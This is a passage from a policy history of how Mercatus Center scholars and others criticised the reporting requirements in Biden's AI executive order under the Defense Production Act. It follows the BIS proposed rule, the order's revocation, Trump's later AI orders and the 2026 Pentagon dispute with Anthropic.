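Ball and Ramakrishnan considered two objections to a spending trigger. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few large developers that a split would be noticed. The second is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a rule that covers only big spenders will miss them. They admitted that they had no very good answer to this. A spending trigger also shares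 some of the weakness Ball found in compute, because research spending is a cost too. It is probably more durable, though, since leading developers tend to put what they save on one model into the next.

Ball had tolerated reporting in his 2024 essay, but the paper went further and called meaningful transparency requirements of some kind "prudent and warranted". It also allowed for a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the rules.

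### Qureshi's case for disclosure

In his July 2024 study for Mercatus, Qureshi repeated his 2023 warning that regulation tends only to tighten. He argued that the harm from AI so far had been minuscule and that onerous rules would fail a cost-benefit test. He called licensing open-source models and monitoring all computing chips "unacceptably authoritarian" and unconstitutional. He thought mandating safety evaluations so early would be a mistake because researchers were still learning how to measure what models could do.

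Yet Qureshi made an exception for disclosure. He thought that AI might begin to improve itself and progress very quickly, and that even the possibility strengthened the case for some monitoring. He said it would be "eminently reasonable" to require developers to disclose training runs above a certain size and large data centres to check their customers' identities. Section 4.2 of the order contained a version of each rule, although its identity checks were aimed at foreign customers of cloud providers. Qureshi described the order's threshold neutrally and did not ask for its removal.

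He expected that a graduate student with an ordinary university cluster would eventually be able to train human-level AI. A disclosure rule based on size would then miss some of the models that mattered, so it could provide early warning but not lasting oversight.

### Mittelsteadt's two briefs

In 2024, Mittelsteadt worried about rules that unintentionally reached too far. His March brief, *Critical Risks*, was about critical infrastructure, a priority of the order. The legal definition of the term, from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, covers anything so vital that its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Under a 2013 presidential directive, officials apply it to 16 sectors, which include casinos, office buildings and cosmetics makers as well as the power grids, pipelines and water systems that most people associate with the term. Using government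 figures, Mittelsteadt calculated that three of the sectors made up more than half of the economy, though this sum may count some output twice because industries supply one another.

This breadth did little harm while the definition was used to share information about threats, but Mittelsteadt worried that Congress had begun to attach regulation to it. A bill meant to cover AI in a few vital systems could also cover driverless taxis and factory robots, and companies might delay investment for years while waiting to learn whether it applied to them.

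The order was one of his examples. It told the Department of Homeland Security to turn NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, without saying which of the 16 sectors should come first. He called this requirement "benign" but thought it would probably produce guidance that did not match what the White House wanted. He wanted Congress to write a much narrower definition. He did not ask for the order's repeal, and he thought government action on AI in truly critical systems was probably warranted.

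*Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt, October 2024) listed policy options for federal leaders. Mittelsteadt is the only named author, but a note describes the brief as a collaboration with Ball. One of its four principles was to regulate conduct, not models. The brief argued that technology changes quickly, while fraud, theft and assault have been crimes for centuries, so laws against such acts will outlast laws about the tools used to commit them. As an example to follow, it cited the Federal Communications Commission's ruling that an existing law on robocalls also applied to AI-generated voices.

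A law against fraud works well when someone can identify the offender and courts can remedy the harm. It is less useful against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the government would want to know about that ability before anyone used it. To address this, the brief proposed to build up the government's capacity to respond and to measure problems as they appeared, for example through surveys by NIST's AI Safety Institute. None of its 11 options dealt with the order's reporting requirements.

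This brief did not call for repeal either. It mentioned the order twice, noting its attention to critical infrastructure and the surge in applications for government AI jobs that followed. It even proposed new duties for the agencies' chief AI officers, whose posts the order had required.

### The proposed reporting rule

While these papers were appearing, BIS was trying to turn section 4.2 into a permanent regulation. It had sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified, and on 11 September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register. The rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. BIS would then send questions on the matters listed in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with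 nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

BIS kept the order's main threshold but raised the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey. BIS justified the reports by saying the defense industry would need to know whether it could obtain and rely on advanced models.

The agency estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 333 hours each, or some eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate supports Mowshowitz's view that the reports would cost little compared with the training, even if the true number of hours was several times higher.

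The rule also had the problem of definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan later described. It counted fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) as training, whereas Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run. It did not specify whether developers should add up the compute from successive runs on the same model.

Comments were due by 11 October. Mercatus scholars do not appear to have filed any, although the rule dealt directly with the threshold Ball had criticised. Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, raised an objection similar to Ball's in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It supported collecting data about the industry but wanted the reporting duty to depend on a model's performance instead of its compute. It also warned that open-source projects, which often have no clear owner, would struggle to report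 who possessed their weights.

BIS appears never to have finalized the rule, which was apparently still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If so, the January 2024 survey was the main use BIS made of its power to compel reports.

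## January 2025 onwards: the legal case against the order, its revocation and what followed

BIS had not yet finished its reporting rule when Mercatus published Mehra's brief in January 2025. Mehra argued that Biden had no authority under the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting requirements. Trump had promised to repeal the order, but she did not know whether he would repeal all of it or what he would replace it with. Congress was also due to renew the act that year. She therefore wrote partly to advise the new administration on how to use the act lawfully.

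### What counts as national defense

Mehra began with the act's definition of "national defense", because it limits the president's powers under the act. The definition covers programmes for military and energy production or construction, aid to foreign countries for their militaries or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Courts generally assume that a term Congress defines in a statute has no other meaning there.

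This still leaves the president a lot of room to use the act, which defines critical infrastructure as broadly as the law Mittelsteadt had criticised. The definition depends partly on harm to "national security". Mehra consulted legal and general dictionaries and concluded that the phrase ordinarily means protecting a nation's sovereignty, safety and critical interests from threats. She accepted that this now includes defending power grids and communication networks against cyberattacks. In her reading, the president may use the act to ensure essential materials are available for such purposes, but not to address a shortage in one region or industry unless it affects defense nationally.

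Mehra contrasted the order with earlier uses of the act. Truman and Eisenhower used it to prioritize defense contracts and expand industry. Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Carter to fund research on synthetic fuels during the energy crisis, and Reagan to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump and Biden used it to speed up vaccine production. In each case, she argued, the country needed something tangible and might not have gotten enough of it, whereas AI was not in short supply. She cited AI market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

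She thought three recent uses of the act had gone too far: Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open, Biden's funding of plans for future pandemics, and Biden's effort to speed up baby formula production. Her history is selective evidence of what presidents have done because she set aside the uses that broke her rule. Those uses may have been unlawful, but they show that presidents of both parties had already read the act more broadly than she did.

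### The major questions doctrine and the "nexus" test

Mehra conceded that the act gives broad power to require "necessary or appropriate" reports, but argued that the reports must still serve the act's purpose of securing critical goods and services. She offered two ways for a court to enforce that limit.

One argument against the order relied on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under it, courts hesitate to let an agency claim a power of great economic or political significance that Congress has not clearly given it. Courts had usually applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and Mehra said only that it was "not inconceivable" that they would extend it to executive orders. Her evidence of significance was also thin. She had no figure for the cost to companies, though she expected them to need specialist staff and perhaps to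 delay products, and BIS's low estimate of the paperwork does not suggest a great economic burden. She also cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024 as a sign that Congress had yet to address the issue.

The other came from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order President Clinton had based on a procurement statute. The statute let him act as he thought necessary, but the court still looked for a "nexus", or direct connection, between the order and the statute's purposes. By analogy, a president who demands information from AI developers must show how it helps secure supplies for national defense, not just that it benefits the country generally. The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is weaker authority for the nexus test than Mehra suggests.

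The nexus test is nevertheless her best argument, because it does not depend on the reports being expensive. But she applied it largely to the wrong parts of the order. She said the reporting requirements were meant to ensure that companies develop AI ethically and securely, to label AI-made content, and to reduce harms such as discrimination and job losses. In her notes, she cited sections 1 and 2(a) for these purposes, but those sections introduce the whole order. The reporting requirements themselves, in section 4.2, had a separate stated purpose that referred to national defense and critical infrastructure, and they did not ask companies about biased hiring software or job losses.

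Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had dealt with this difficulty better ten months earlier in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He acknowledged that the order also mentioned biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but argued that the act addresses only one kind of risk to national security, the risk that American industry cannot supply what defense and disaster recovery need. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous for reasons unrelated to supply.

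BIS's argument that the defense industry needs reliable models partly answers this. It justifies asking about a model's reliability and security better than it justifies asking whether the model could help a terrorist. A court might have upheld some of the reporting requirements and rejected others.

### The 2012 precedent

The Discourse author had defended Biden by citing the Obama administration's 2012 survey of telecommunications companies as a precedent. Mehra did not address that survey. She quoted the provision that lets the government gather information for studies of the industrial base, but she discussed no earlier study. Her history mostly covers orders and funding, which fall under other parts of the act.

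Mehra's emphasis on shortages also fits that power poorly. The government may need to study an industry to find out whether there is a shortage. Chilson noted that officials most often use the power for assessments that help them decide where to spend money on expanding production. Mehra could have argued that section 4.2 was different because Biden was not planning such spending, but she did not.

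No court appears to have decided whether the Defense Production Act authorised section 4.2. Thierer (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*, cited a lawsuit that the AFP Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, had filed over the order that January, but there is no known ruling on the question in that case.

### A narrower order against foreign threats

Mehra proposed that the president keep using the act for AI, but through a new order aimed at foreign adversaries such as China. She favored this focus partly because the Constitution gives the president independent power over foreign affairs and courts tend to defer to its use. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries without raising the major questions doctrine.

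The new order would need to have a concrete connection to national defense, identify a specific threat and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. General worry about technological competition would not be enough. Mehra also wanted to drop the compute thresholds and "burdensome disclosure mandates", which she thought would slow American developers and thereby help China. Her examples of lawful measures included paying for autonomous weapons and protecting the supply of chips for defense. The president could also require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure.

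That last measure would be more intrusive than section 4.2, which required reports but did not tell companies how to train their models. Mehra also thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign threats. Under her approach, much of section 4.2 could therefore have survived if Biden had tied each question to a specific threat. She objected more to the order's purposes and breadth than to compulsory disclosure itself.

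According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the Supreme Court later used the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. This suggests that the doctrine can reach a president's own measures, as Mehra had thought possible. But tariffs are also aimed at foreign countries, so presenting an AI order as a response to foreign threats might protect it less than she hoped.

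### The revocation and the official reasons

In December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed the order, Trump had promised to cancel it. The Republicans put the promise in their platform in July 2024. As Fortune reported, they called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In its place they promised AI development rooted in free speech and "Human Flourishing".

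Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. He explained the revocations collectively, saying that the previous administration had filled the government with "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He did not say which of these descriptions applied to the AI order.

On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave more specific reasons. He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and said that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. He told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The White House also called Biden's requirements for companies unnecessarily burdensome in a fact sheet.

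Mercatus scholars had also complained about burdens on innovation, but so had many others. Neither of Trump's orders mentioned the Defense Production Act or compute thresholds, the subjects of the most distinctive Mercatus work. The official reasons for the revocation are much closer to the party platform than to that work.

### Possible influence on the revocation

Most of the Mercatus work came too late to have caused Trump's original promise. Mehra's notes cite an online dictionary she consulted on 1 January 2025, so her brief came out less than three weeks before the revocation and more than a year after the promise. Trump also did not follow her main recommendation, since the January orders did not use the Defense Production Act to address foreign AI threats.

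The earlier Discourse article defended Biden's use of the act, and Mittelsteadt's December 2023 comment was about the government's own use of AI. Abbott's post is a more plausible influence on Trump's campaign because he wanted Biden to withdraw the regulatory provisions, but there is no known link between the two.

The Federalist, a conservative magazine, brought Mittelsteadt's warning about federal AI adoption to a wider Republican audience in April 2024. But most of the article was an attack on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded work on AI risk, and on what the writer saw as political censorship. The platform's language about "Radical Leftwing ideas" resembles those parts of the article, not Mittelsteadt's point about budgets and administration. The article could only have reinforced a promise Trump had already made.

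The House hearing on 21 March 2024 is a more obvious place to look for influence, since its subject was whether Biden had exceeded his powers. Three of the four witnesses listed in the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), criticised the order: Thierer of R Street, Jennifer Huddleston of Cato, and Chilson. The fourth, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, defended it and said Biden had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had failed to act.

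Nobody at the hearing mentioned Mercatus. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called Biden's use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. *White House Overreach on AI* (Huddleston 2024) relied on an article from the American Enterprise Institute for its discussion of the act. Chilson's written statement cited no Mercatus work. Thierer linked to an unrelated Discourse essay about science fiction but cited none of the magazine's writing on the order. He may have brought ideas from his twelve years at Mercatus to the hearing, but that would not mean the centre's critiques of this order influenced Congress.

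The witnesses seem not to have read the Discourse article. When Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier case, although the 2012 survey would have been an obvious example. Chilson's answer also seems inconsistent with his written statement, which described industry assessments as the common use of the information power.

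Silicon Valley investors had more direct access to Trump. Marc Andreessen had criticised the order's scrutiny of the most powerful models, and he and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024. On their podcast that July, Horowitz read out the platform's promise to repeal the order and said they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. His account is evidence of contact with the candidate about AI policy, and no comparable evidence exists for the Mercatus scholars. It does not show that the two investors caused the revocation, because Trump had already promised it in December 2023.

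### Ball and the policy that followed

Ball's influence on what replaced the order is much easier to establish. MeriTalk reported that he joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025, about three months after the revocation. *Dean Woodley Ball*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, describes him as the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, and the interview series Statecraft calls him the plan's organising author. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), and Ball announced his departure on 11 August.

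The plan took an approach Ball had favoured in 2024. It called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, without a general duty to report models above a compute threshold. Although Ball was an author of the plan, not every recommendation was necessarily his own view, because Trump had ordered it in January, before Ball arrived, and a government plan also reflects what senior officials want.

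Mercatus may have contributed indirectly to the plan, because Ball began his career as a policy writer there, but he wrote the plan as a White House official.

### Voluntary testing returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that returned to one of the concerns behind section 4.2 of Biden's order, that AI models could find and exploit software flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the new order to Mythos, an Anthropic model. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under section 4.2, companies were to report the results of any tests of this and certain other abilities.

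Under the new order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. Officials will use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones the scheme covers. The White House had also considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but technology companies and some officials objected.

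The design avoids two of the Mercatus criticisms. It measures what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it, which addresses Ball's complaint about thresholds. Because companies take part voluntarily, the president does not need the Defense Production Act to compel them. But the government gets less early warning, since section 4.2 had also covered planned training runs. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

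### The Defense Production Act after Biden's order

After Mehra wrote, the act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. That December, Congress moved the act's expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, though a few provisions are permanent. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act for another five years and change some of its powers.

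The Defense Production Act's status after 30 September 2026 is unclear. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December and extends many programmes, but the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) does not name the act among them. The administration evidently thought it could still use the act, since in October it planned to spend money under it to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

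The government also continues to survey industry. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defense. Newsroom America files the announcement under the Defense Production Act. Whatever its exact legal basis, the survey is directly connected with defense supply, and Mehra found no such connection in section 4.2.

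The most aggressive proposal to use the act on an AI company came from the Trump administration. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to invoke the act or declare the company a supply-chain risk.

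Biden had used only Title VII, whereas Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use the compulsory powers of Title I, and called this "an enormous escalation". He also thought Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all, although it did not make every demand lawful. This gives some support to Mehra's warning that Biden had set a problematic precedent. But her proposed limit would not clearly have protected Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted the technology for military use, which is central to the act's definition of national defense.

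No order under the Defense Production Act appears to have followed. The Pentagon instead blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The case concerns the exclusion of Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain and does not settle whether Biden's reporting requirements were lawful.

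### Where Mittelsteadt and Ball stand now

It is unclear whether Mittelsteadt has written about the Defense Production Act since he moved to Cato. His colleagues there, whose views he may not share, have criticised both parties' use of it. Huddleston called the threat to Anthropic an overstep by the executive branch, according to the Cato Institute. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) described the act as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

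After leaving the White House, Ball became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation described its scholars as among the most widely cited voices in the Anthropic dispute, but that does not establish what Ball himself thought of the threat to use the act. When he announced in 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, one of the few companies that section 4.2 would have covered, he said that his team would help the company's leadership "shape frontier AI policy", Republic World reported.
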